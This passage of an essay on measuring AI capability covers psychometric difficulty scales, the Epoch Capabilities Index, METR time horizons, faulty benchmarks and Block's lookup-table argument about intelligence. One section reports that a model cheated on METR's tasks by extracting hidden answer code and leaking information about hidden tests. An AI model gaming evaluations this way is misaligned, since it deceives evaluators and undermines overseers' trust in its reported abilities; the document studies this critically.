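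### Ability as a level of difficulty

In his 1993 survey *Human Cognitive Abilities*, the psychologist John B. Carroll defined ability by the level of difficulty at which a person succeeds at a certain class of tasks when all conditions appear favourable. A high jumper's ability, for example, is roughly the height she can clear on a good day. The favourable conditions correspond to the flat road and still air in the definition of a car's top speed.

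Carroll had worked out the idea in a chapter of *The Influence of Cognitive Psychology on Testing* (Ronning, Glover and colleagues, 1987). One of his examples is a musical pitch test from 1919, in which listeners hear two tones and say whether the second is higher or lower. The gap between the tones ranges from 30 hertz, about a semitone, down to half a hertz. Carroll gave the test to about 1,100 college students, divided them into ten groups by total score, and plotted how often each group was right at each gap. All the groups did worse as the gap narrowed, and their curves had much the same shape, but some groups began to fail at much wider gaps than others. Someone who hears no difference will still be right half the time, so Carroll put the threshold at 75 per cent, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The best group reached it at a gap of about 1.25 hertz and the worst at about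 20.

It is obvious what makes a question about pitch difficult, but for other abilities researchers have to find out. Carroll's colleagues gave 119 school pupils drawings of piles of blocks and asked them to count the blocks. In the sample questions Carroll shows, every pupil correctly counted an irregular pile with no hidden blocks, but only 39 per cent correctly counted one with many hidden blocks. He concluded that the test mainly measures the ability to visualise hidden blocks. It also measures some arithmetic, because pupils can count a regular pile by multiplying.

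So on Carroll's view, we learn what an ability is by finding out what makes the tasks harder. This can show that a test has a misleading name. In some questions on the SAT, an American college entrance test, students complete analogies. Even students with very low scores had a fairly good chance of completing a simple one. The hard questions used subtler rules and less familiar words, so scores depended on how well students handled these rather than on whether they understood analogies as such.

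A threshold can describe someone's ability only if the tasks can be ordered so that people who can do the harder ones can nearly always do the easier ones. The Scottish psychologist David Walker called tests with this property "unig" and the rest "hig", from "higgledy-piggledy". A test that is unig for people may be hig for machines. If a machine proved difficult theorems but often got simple sums wrong, no threshold on a mathematics test that ran from sums to theorems would describe its ability.

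### The logistic curve

Even when tasks are in order, nobody goes from always succeeding to always failing at one exact point. A common way to model the gradual change is a *logistic* curve:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the subject's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, and $a$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get harder. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a subject whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of success. With $a = 1$ and an ability of 2, the chance of success is 73 per cent at difficulty 1 and 27 per cent at difficulty 3. Each unit of difficulty divides the odds by about 2.7. For tests where people can guess, such as the one on pitch, Carroll used a version of the formula whose lowest value is the probability of guessing correctly instead of zero.

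The ability in the formula is *latent*, meaning that testers don't observe it but estimate it from successes and failures. Suppose a machine solves 73 of 100 problems of difficulty 1 and 27 of 100 problems of difficulty 3. An ability of 2 fits these results best. The formula then predicts that the machine would solve about 12 per cent of problems of difficulty 4, even though it hasn't attempted any.

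The prediction could fail if the harder problems require a different ability, if someone misjudged their difficulty, or if the curve changes shape beyond the range of the test. The 200 results can't rule out any of these possibilities, since they all come from problems of difficulty 1 or 3.

The formula also needs a value for each problem's difficulty. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that *item response theory*, the branch of psychology that uses such curves, infers abilities and difficulties together from the results of a population of test takers. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015) point out in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* that the difficulty of an intelligence test question depends on the percentage of people in a sample who solve it. They doubt that norms for one population carry over to another, and adult norms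 don't carry over even to children. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is hard for us and easy for a pocket calculator, so a scale based on human results would misjudge its difficulty for machines.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses a logistic curve to compare models that have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. If every model had taken every benchmark, there would be 6,802 scores, so about four fifths of the table was empty. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models would do little to connect the rest. Their formula treats a whole benchmark as a single item:

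$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A computer finds the values of all these numbers that make the formula best match the known scores.

Two models can be placed on the same scale without taking the same test. Suppose model P scores 73 per cent on benchmark X, and model Q scores 73 per cent on benchmark Y. A third model, R, scores 50 per cent on X and 27 per cent on Y. If both slopes are 1, Y is one unit harder than X. P's ability is one unit above the difficulty of X, and Q's is one unit above the difficulty of Y, so Q is one unit more capable than P. The formula predicts that Q would score 88 per cent on X, which it has not taken.

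Only differences on this scale are meaningful, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of an easy benchmark called WinoGrande, which gives GPT-4 a score of 1.60, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The public version of the index uses other units, in which Epoch AI gave GPT-4 about 126, GPT-5 150 and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra 167. The step from GPT-5 to Astra was therefore about 70 per cent as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and Ho and colleagues suggest comparing scores in this way. Astra's score is a third higher than GPT-4's, but this doesn't mean that Astra is a third more capable, since the zero point is arbitrary.

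For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for an average of 81 per cent of the variation in the scores. The formula was fitted to those same scores, so this shows that a single number per model summarises the known results well, but it is weaker evidence that the number would predict new ones.

The method assumes that one number captures a model's capability, which its inventors say is not strictly true. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Roughly the reverse was true of Google's Gemini models. The choice of benchmarks also affects how much each kind of problem counts. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence, just as splitting a kind of problem into algebra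 and geometry reversed the order of models A and B.

The estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks. If most models score close to zero on a new benchmark, their results are on the flat part of the curve, where large differences in difficulty barely change the score. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

### Time horizons

A manager can't tell from a capability of 2.65 which jobs to give a model. The research nonprofit METR measures difficulty in a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *50 per cent time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks from two existing collections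 and on 66 new, shorter ones. The horizon of o3 was about 110 minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. A model might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

METR uses a logistic curve here too, with the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. Each doubling of the time therefore makes a task harder by the same amount. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These two points determine the rest of the curve:

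| Time a person needs for the task | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The length of task a model can do depends on how reliably it has to do it, so which horizon matters depends on how serious a failure would be. Someone who can easily check the work and throw away the bad half may find the model useful for five-hour tasks. But if a job consists of ten 27-minute tasks that must all succeed, the chance of finishing it is only about 11 per cent, assuming the failures are independent.

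The curve is based on a limited number of tasks, so the estimates are rough. METR put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Long tasks are especially scarce because someone has to design them and find out how long they take people. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed others that had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. As a result, the estimates for the same models changed somewhat.

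According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best models were already close to solving every task in the enlarged set. This is a problem for the method as well as for the choice of tasks. When a model solves nearly every task, the estimate of its ability depends on a handful of failures. If it solves them all, a higher ability always fits the results slightly better than a lower one, so the data give no upper limit and the estimate depends on the statistician's prior assumptions.

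The method also assumes that human time measures how difficult a task is for a machine. There is some evidence for this within software. Ho and colleagues took about 60 per cent of the models that METR had measured, related their capability scores to the logarithms of their horizons, and used the other models as a check. The scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. Since the scores come from a broad mixture of benchmarks, the two methods seem to measure something in common. It doesn't follow that a model with a five-hour horizon can do five hours of a nurse's or a lawyer's work. Even for programming, Kwa and colleagues make their forecasts conditional on the results generalising to real-world software tasks.

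### Rating what a task demands

An average score is very little help in predicting how a system will do on a new task. Computers beat the best chess players in the late 1990s but took another 20 years to beat the best Go players, even though Go looks like a similar kind of game. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo uses this example to argue that we should test for abilities rather than tasks. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines an ability as a property that lets an individual do well across a range of tasks. If we know which abilities a new task requires, and how much of each, we may be able to predict whether a system would succeed at it.

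In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built 18 scales for this purpose. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, branches of knowledge such as natural science, and other features that make a question harder. Each scale has a written guide to what a question requires at each level, from 0 to 5 or above. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

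A language model applies the guides, which makes it practical to rate far more questions than human experts could. Zhou and colleagues obtained 289,944 ratings, 18 for each of 16,108 questions from 63 existing tasks, and checked that the ratings agreed well with human ones. They ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted how each model's success fell as the demand on each scale rose. They used these curves to estimate 18 abilities for every model.

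The resulting profile can explain failures as well as predict them. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task demands more of the second ability than the system has. Its strength in the third ability doesn't help. The Epoch index can't represent this kind of mismatch, because it rates each model on a single capability.

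A model's profile doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike an IQ score or a place on Epoch's scale. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* says this is because language models can now cheaply rate a question's difficulty from its text, and because an AI system can answer thousands of questions, which would tire a person.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings predict results on new questions. For each model, they trained a simple program to estimate the chance of success from a question's demands and how easy its answer was to guess. The program predicted individual results better than rival methods that learned directly from the text of the questions, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen in training. This is the most direct evidence any of the three methods offers for claims about tasks nobody has set, because the researchers could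 compare the predictions with what the models went on to do. But predictions can be better than those of rival methods and still be too unreliable for some purposes. The new tasks also came from benchmarks, and benchmark questions differ from a week of office work in many more ways than they differ from one another.

Two of the 18 scales measure features that distort test scores. One measures how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised a common one. The other measures volume, because a machine that gets each addition right 95 per cent of the time will complete an exercise of ten without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time, even though each sum is no harder than it would be alone. A separate scale, outside the 18, measures how hard the answer is to guess. Someone who ignored these features would overestimate the ability of a model that had memorised the questions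 and underestimate one that faced long exercises.

Other researchers have begun to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o to rate questions on 16 of them, to choose a small set that can stand in for a larger benchmark. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) adapts the approach to jobs, with levels from 0 to 5. Most adults would meet a level 1 demand, but only a small minority would meet a level 5 demand. Levels aren't equivalent across abilities, so a model with a higher level for working memory than for understanding other minds isn't necessarily better at working memory in any absolute sense. Defining the levels by how many people would meet them makes them easy to understand, but it again raises the worry of Besold and colleagues that the tasks only a few people can do may not be the ones that are hard for a machine.

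### One success and one failure

All three methods combine many results. But testers often have to decide what to conclude from a single result, such as the first time a model writes a working computer virus.

Suppose a machine that can do a task succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, because a poor prompt or a missing tool sometimes gets in its way, while a machine that can't do it succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Success is then 60 times as likely if the machine has the ability, but failure is only about 2.5 times as likely if it doesn't. If we initially think the machine is equally likely to have or lack the ability, one success should raise our confidence that it has it to 98 per cent, while one failure should lower it to 29 per cent.

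After five independent failures, the figure would be about 1 per cent. But if the same bad prompt caused all five, they are hardly more evidence than one failure. This is why it is hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. More runs help only if they also vary whatever might have kept the model from succeeding.

Success is much weaker evidence of an ability when luck or memory could explain it. On a question with four possible answers, a machine without the ability will be right 25 per cent of the time by guessing, and a machine with the ability will be right 70 per cent of the time if it guesses whenever something interferes. One success then favours the ability by less than three to one, about as much as one failure counts against it. Memorisation can weaken the evidence even more. If there is a 40 per cent chance that a machine without the ability has memorised the answer, even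 a perfect answer favours the ability by at most 2.5 to one. Counting only the best of many attempts also weakens the evidence, because a machine without the ability is more likely to succeed at least once by luck.

The logistic formula lacks this asymmetry. It treats every failure as a result of the task's difficulty, whereas Carroll's definition counts only occasions when the conditions appear favourable. Suppose a machine with an ability of 5 loses one correct answer in ten because it writes the answer in the wrong format. On problems of difficulty 0, where it should almost never fail, it will score about 89 per cent. With $a = 1$, fitting the formula to this score gives an ability of about 2.1, and predicts that the machine would solve 13 per cent of problems of difficulty 4. It would actually solve 66 per cent of them. A small fault unrelated to difficulty can therefore cause a large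 error when we extrapolate from easy problems to hard ones.

### Tests that reject correct answers

A capable model may fail a test because the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, on which the Claude models did well, consists of 500 programming problems. To solve one, a model has to change software so that it passes a set of hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that its models had often failed to solve. At least 82 of these (59.4 per cent) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

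The audit looked only at problems that models often failed, so we can't conclude that 59 per cent of the whole set is faulty. But the 82 faulty problems it found are more than 16 per cent of the 500. A model could write correct programs for all of them and still fail some. This made little difference to the comparison when most models scored 30 or 40 per cent. It matters much more once the best models solve most of the sound problems, because faulty tests then cause most of the remaining failures.

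OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This can raise scores, whereas overly strict tests lower them, but the two errors don't simply cancel out. If a hidden test accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that remembers the official solution will pass, and a model that works out its own may not. A model that is worse at programming could then score higher because it remembers more solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability.

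Combining benchmarks doesn't remove such errors. Ho and colleagues included SWE-bench Verified in their index, and they acknowledge that the index inherits the limitations of its sources, including wrong reference answers that limit the possible score. They suggest that users of the method could give more weight to the benchmarks they trust. This would help, but someone would first have to do an audit like OpenAI's for each of the other 37 benchmarks.

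### Three horizons for one model

A test can also accept answers it should reject. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it slipped code that revealed information about the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions.

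METR worked out the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The news site Transformer, in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots. The comparison illustrates the size of the gap well, but a scale is supposed to measure the same thing both times, and the three figures for Sol measure different things.

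Counting cheating as failure measures how often Sol completes a task by the rules when it behaves as it normally does. This is METR's standard method, and it suits an employer who wants honest work. But it may underestimate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on legitimately if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to satisfy the scoring program by any means. That is also a real ability, and it might matter to someone worried about security, but the time a person needs to write a piece of software is a poor guide to how hard it is to find the answer in a hidden file.

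Harding and Sharadin's account supports leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated, since a model that is looking for the answer key isn't trying to do the task. But the cheating was not spread evenly over the tasks, and without those attempts METR had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. So the treatment that best fits the definition of ability gives an estimate too uncertain to use, with an interval that extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

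Repeating the test with a warning against cheating might produce better data. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But like any instruction, the warning might also change how well the model does the task.

METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of what Sol could do. But it judged from the long-term trend and scores on other benchmarks that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI had supplied those scores and had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

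## Whether the right counterfactuals are enough for intelligence

Suppose a tester knew exactly how a machine would respond to anything anyone might say to it, and every response would be sensible. On the dispositional view, the machine needs nothing more to count as intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block disagrees, arguing that the same counterfactuals could be true of two machines even though one thinks and the other only looks up its replies.

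### From passing a test to having a capacity

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block defends *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, so his argument doesn't concern how clever a thinker is.

Block attacks a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If intelligence meant passing the test, a machine that passed by luck would be intelligent, and one that failed because of a blown fuse would not. So before attacking the definition, Block improves it. He first replaces passing the test with being disposed to pass it, which makes a single result only evidence of intelligence.

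Block next removes the judge, because people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A judge could also be too strict and reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. Block asks instead whether the replies are sensible, and assumes for the sake of argument that we could define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence.

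Finally, he replaces the disposition with a capacity. An intelligent machine might play dumb because it believed this was in its interest, and a paralysed person may be unable to reply. Neither is disposed to reply sensibly, but both have the capacity, because they would do so if they had suitable beliefs and desires and a working means of expression. He therefore defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This includes remarks that nobody will ever make, so the definition isn't open to the objection that it considers only actual behaviour.

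This is close to Barack and Jaegle's claim that an intelligent agent would succeed if it were motivated and conditions allowed. Block's argument against it goes as follows:

1. If the capacity is enough for intelligence, everything that has the capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine could have the capacity by looking up its replies in a store of conversations.
3. That machine would have no intelligence.
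4. So the capacity is not enough, and intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

### Aunt Bertha's conversations

Someone can type only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list all the strings that make up a conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that match everything typed so far and picks again. A tidier version stores a tree with one reply to each possible remark at each point.

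The machine can answer even questions that no judge will ask, so it has the capacity. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956, as Shieber (2007) notes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. Block extends the idea to a robot that would act as a person would in every situation. Such a robot is possible in principle if its senses distinguish only a finite number of inputs, as a digital camera does.

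Block thinks the conversation machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it there. He thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though clever people built it. He also doesn't think a machine has to work as we do to be intelligent. He would call Martians intelligent if they traded with us and wrote for our journals, even if they processed information very differently.

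To show that good results can mislead us about intelligence, Block describes Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so he plays brilliantly without thinking about chess. But this example doesn't count against the dispositional view, because if Jones is a poor player, he would lose to either grandmaster alone, so he lacks the capacity as well as the intelligence. Block's machine with stored conversations is a stronger counterexample because it does have the capacity to respond sensibly.

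Block's better reason is that the machine's processing is too simple. He says the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, without programmers. He thinks intelligent processing has a "richness" he can't define, though he suggests it may involve applying general principles. He compares this to rejecting a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive, which we can do without having a better definition.

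An internal mistake would affect a person and the table differently. A person uses one method to answer millions of sums, so a mistake in the method would spoil many answers. The table has a separate entry for each answer, and a mistyped entry would spoil only the conversations that reach it. Nothing in the table explains why its many correct replies are all correct.

*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls this "blockhead" argument the best one against a behavioural test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often present it as a decisive objection to the idea that some purely behavioural condition guarantees a mind.

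### A table too big to build

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Take a conversation of only 300 characters, about 60 words, using 26 letters and a space. The number of possible strings is

$$27^{300} \approx 10^{429}$$

Most of these strings are gibberish, but a judge is free to type them. If we count only ordinary English, which Shannon estimated to carry about one bit per character, there are still about $2^{300}$, or $10^{90}$, strings. For an hour-long conversation, Block assumes 100 sentences from a stock of $10^{15}$ meaningful ones, which gives $10^{1500}$ strings. He accepts that this exceeds the number of particles in the universe.

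Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition is a claim about the concept of intelligence. If someone defined a bird as an animal that flies, we could object by describing a flightless bird even if none had ever existed. Block also considers whether the definition could be a law of psychology instead. But physics prevents us from building the machine, by limiting how much information matter can store. With different physical laws, the machine could exist alongside people whose psychology was the same as ours.

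Block is right that physical impossibility alone doesn't rescue the definition, but the impossibility does give us a reason to be less sure of his third premise. Our sense that lookup tables are stupid comes from small ones, such as a list of stock replies, which fail as soon as someone says something the list doesn't cover. A table that never failed would be so unlike these that it may be unclear whether our ordinary concept of intelligence applies to it.

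A defender of the dispositional view could also claim, more modestly, that even if the capacity isn't the same thing as intelligence, anything that has it in a universe like ours is intelligent. This claim would be nearly as useful to people who have to judge real machines.

### What a short conversation can rule out

Shieber, a computer scientist, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, and that passing a Turing test therefore can't guarantee intelligence. But he argues that passing is extremely strong evidence of intelligence if we assume a limit on the machine's storage.

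He begins with how a judge can get from a few conversations to a general capacity. Suppose that a machine has the capacity if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A judge chooses $k$ of them at random, and the machine does well in three quarters. The chance that a machine without the capacity would do this is less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

This is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations, and about 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000.

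A machine that has memorised its replies needs an entry for every conversation it could handle, including those the judge didn't choose. If each character carries one bit of information, each extra character doubles the number of entries, so storing replies to only half of the possible conversations would let the same storage cover conversations just one character longer. The table shows roughly how long a conversation a machine could cover with a given amount of storage, generously assuming that each entry takes up only one bit.

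| Storage | Bits | Characters covered |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion numbers of 16 bits each | $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ | 44 |
| The universe, on the lowest estimate Shieber cites | $10^{90}$ | 299 |
| The universe, on his preferred estimate | $10^{120}$ | 399 |
| The universe, on his most generous estimate | $10^{200}$ | 664 |
| A universe that holds far more than he thinks possible | $10^{1200}$ | 3,986 |

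Shieber rounds the generous estimate up to 670 characters, or about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Only the judge's remarks multiply the number of entries, though, because a tree needs just one reply to each. If the machine talks as much as the judge, the conversation will last nearly a minute and a half. A bigger machine would barely lengthen the conversation. In *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (Shieber, 2014), the maximum length depends on the radius of the storage and how densely it holds information. At a fixed density, doubling the radius gives eight times the volume, which is enough for three more characters.

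This is a strong argument against complete memorisation. The first row of the table could describe a large language model with a trillion weights. If such a model replies sensibly to long requests on any subject we choose, it can't be looking up whole conversations. It may still have memorised the answers to particular test questions, because that takes very little storage.

The argument doesn't exclude every unintelligent machine. Block suggests combining a fairly small table with tricks like ELIZA's, and imitating someone who rambles and doesn't listen. He admits that such tricks only delay the point at which the table becomes too big, but the delay might be long enough. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and leaves open whether some other argument against the test succeeds.

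His result also depends on how the judge runs the test. A six-line program could pass two tests at once by relaying each judge's messages to the other, much as Jones played chess. Someone who reads a transcript afterwards has weaker evidence than the judge, because the questions may have been chosen to suit the machine.

### Putting efficiency in the definition

Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that we redefine intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion in the resources required. This fits the view of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who thought that the task of intelligence was to prevent such explosions. Chollet's definition also includes efficiency, but it concerns how much training a system needs rather than how the system produces its replies.

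Block answers that this concedes psychologism, because it places a condition on what happens inside the system. That seems correct, but the concession is small, because the new definition would exclude the table and still allow Martians and machines to think in very different ways.

He also points out that "without an explosion" is ambiguous. If it means the explosion never comes, people may fail the test too, because our methods may work only on the short problems we face. If it means the explosion comes too late to matter, some version of the table may pass. Shieber's version of the definition largely avoids this problem by comparing the length of the conversations a system can handle with the size of its memory. A person can sustain a conversation far longer than a table stored in a human brain could cover, even if her methods would eventually break down.

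Block's remaining objection is that the change is *ad hoc*, made only to exclude his example. Shieber replies that the table bothers us because it has memorised everything, and a ban on exponential storage excludes that precisely. Block expects other counterexamples, such as a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations over and over, so it needn't require exponential storage. Block thinks the computer would only be calculating where particles go, even when you would be doing philosophy.

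This computer is a less convincing example of an unintelligent machine than the table. It produces its replies through a process with the same structure as the one in your brain, and an error in that process would affect many replies. Block says only that such machines are arguably unintelligent, and he later told Shieber that his claim about machines that simulate a person's psychology went too far.

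### Whether there is anything beyond the capacity

Some people deny that the table lacks anything. Shieber explains their view by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. A boy who coughs and stays in bed may be faking a cold, because having a cold means having a certain germ. But if Pietro has talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say that he is faking his fluency. Dennett and others who accept the Turing test think that intelligence, like fluency, doesn't depend on a particular hidden cause.

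One of Block's examples raises doubts even about fluency. Someone who understands only English could memorise a table of Chinese replies and hold a conversation in Chinese. Most people would probably not call this person fluent. A defender of the capacity view can reply that the memoriser lacks many other abilities, such as translating a sentence into English or following Chinese directions to a station. That would explain our reluctance without appealing to a hidden internal cause. But this reply doesn't work for Block's robot, which has stored responses for those situations too.

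*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, something must be wrong with what the machine says or would say. One possible fault is that it has nothing to say once the hour is over, when Aunt Bertha would happily continue. Block answers that people can't continue forever either, because they die. We might be able to go on indefinitely if we had unlimited memory and never got bored, but he argues that this claim relies on facts about our mental mechanisms, which a behaviourist can't appeal to.

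However, someone can hold that intelligence is a disposition without being a behaviourist. Barack and Jaegle include motivation in their conditional, and Lewis includes the causal basis in his analysis. A defender of this view could say that if we gave a person more memory, the same mechanism would produce further sensible replies, whereas if we gave the table more blank tape, it would still stop after an hour.

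If we allow counterfactuals about changes inside a system, almost any difference in processing will show up in one of them. The dispositional view then no longer conflicts with psychologism, because the right counterfactuals already include facts about how the system works. If we allow only counterfactuals about inputs and replies, Block's table is a good reason to think these counterfactuals aren't enough to define intelligence, even if they are excellent evidence of it.

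### The dispositions of objects and the abilities of agents

Another way to keep the dispositional view is to count only certain dispositions as intelligence. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, agree with Ryle that being intelligent is nothing more than having a rich set of dispositions. But in their view, these dispositions differ from fragility in more than complexity.

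People and animals acquire their abilities through practice, in which they attempt something, get feedback and adjust. Without further practice the abilities fade, as a second language does. A glass, by contrast, becomes and stays fragile without doing anything. Kasirzadeh and McGeer call the abilities *agent-centred* dispositions and fragility an *object-centred* one. They also use Ryle's distinction between habits and skills, and reserve "intelligent" for skills.

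| | How it begins | What practice does later | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-centred disposition | With the object's structure | Nothing | Fragility |
| Habit | With practice | Keeps it the same | A dog sitting on command |
| Skill | With practice | Keeps changing it | Mountaineering |

A mountaineer could handle an endless variety of situations, but it is hard to believe that her brain is already prepared for all of them. Kasirzadeh and McGeer reply that it doesn't have to be, because she adjusts as she goes. What she would do on a difficult climb depends partly on what she would learn on the way up.

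Kasirzadeh and McGeer apply their criteria to two kinds of AI. Older *rule-based* systems follow logical rules that a programmer wrote. If an opponent keeps beating a rule-based chess program with the same strategy, the program never develops an answer to it. They conclude that such systems have only object-centred dispositions, however complex their behaviour.

Reinforcement-learning systems improve through feedback, so they have agent-centred abilities. Simple ones, which learn to balance a pole or find their way through a maze, have something like habits. More advanced ones, such as the Go program AlphaGo, have something closer to skills. But Kasirzadeh and McGeer call these abilities *blended*, because they differ from human ones. The systems learn differently from people, and their abilities don't fade without practice. The systems don't get tired or distracted, but a small change in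 conditions may make them fail when a person wouldn't. They also adapt less easily than people to new circumstances, although the advanced systems are improving.

The criteria are harder to apply when a developer copies a trained system. The copy has never practised anything, but it can do everything the original can. Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that an exact duplicate of a skilled animal would have the same abilities. Practice may therefore explain how systems usually get their abilities, but a system can have an ability it never practised. And if the developer stops all further training, the system no longer improves with practice or declines without it, so in that respect it resembles the glass.

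The question of whether a system would adjust if it kept failing seems to survive. This is another counterfactual, so their distinction adds detail to the dispositional view without replacing it. It also gives a reason to deny that Block's table is intelligent, since the table would give the same bad reply tomorrow as today. But requiring a system to adjust may be too strict, because it would also exclude a program that solved new problems brilliantly by fixed methods, and the mathematician who can no longer retain anything new.

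### Intelligence and the dormitive virtue

Even if we agree about which dispositions count, saying that a machine solved a problem because it was intelligent may not explain anything. Molière mocked people who explained why opium makes us sleep by saying it has a "dormitive virtue", a power of causing sleep. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, thinks we do much the same when we observe intelligent behaviour and infer an inner capacity responsible for it. He reports a similar criticism of *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer from correlations between people's scores on different tests. Critics say the only evidence for *g* is the correlations it is supposed to explain.

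One version of the objection is that a disposition can't cause its manifestation because the two are linked by meaning. *The Material Mind* replies that only the general statement is true by definition. Anything with a dormitive virtue tends to make people sleep, but it doesn't follow that opium made Paul sleep last night. He may have taken a stimulant with it and fallen asleep hours later because he was exhausted.

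Explaining a particular event by a disposition also indicates where to look for the cause. A glass may break when it lands because it was fragile or because there was a mine on the floor. Similarly, if we say that a model solved an equation because it is good at algebra, we deny that it found the answer in the prompt. This is informative, although it doesn't show how the model solved the equation.

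Ryle had a different reason for denying that dispositions are causes. He argued that when a man passes the salt, the cause is an event, such as hearing his neighbour ask for it, and not the politeness he has had for years. But lasting conditions can contribute to an effect too. The current in a wire depends on a voltage and a resistance that may both stay constant all day.

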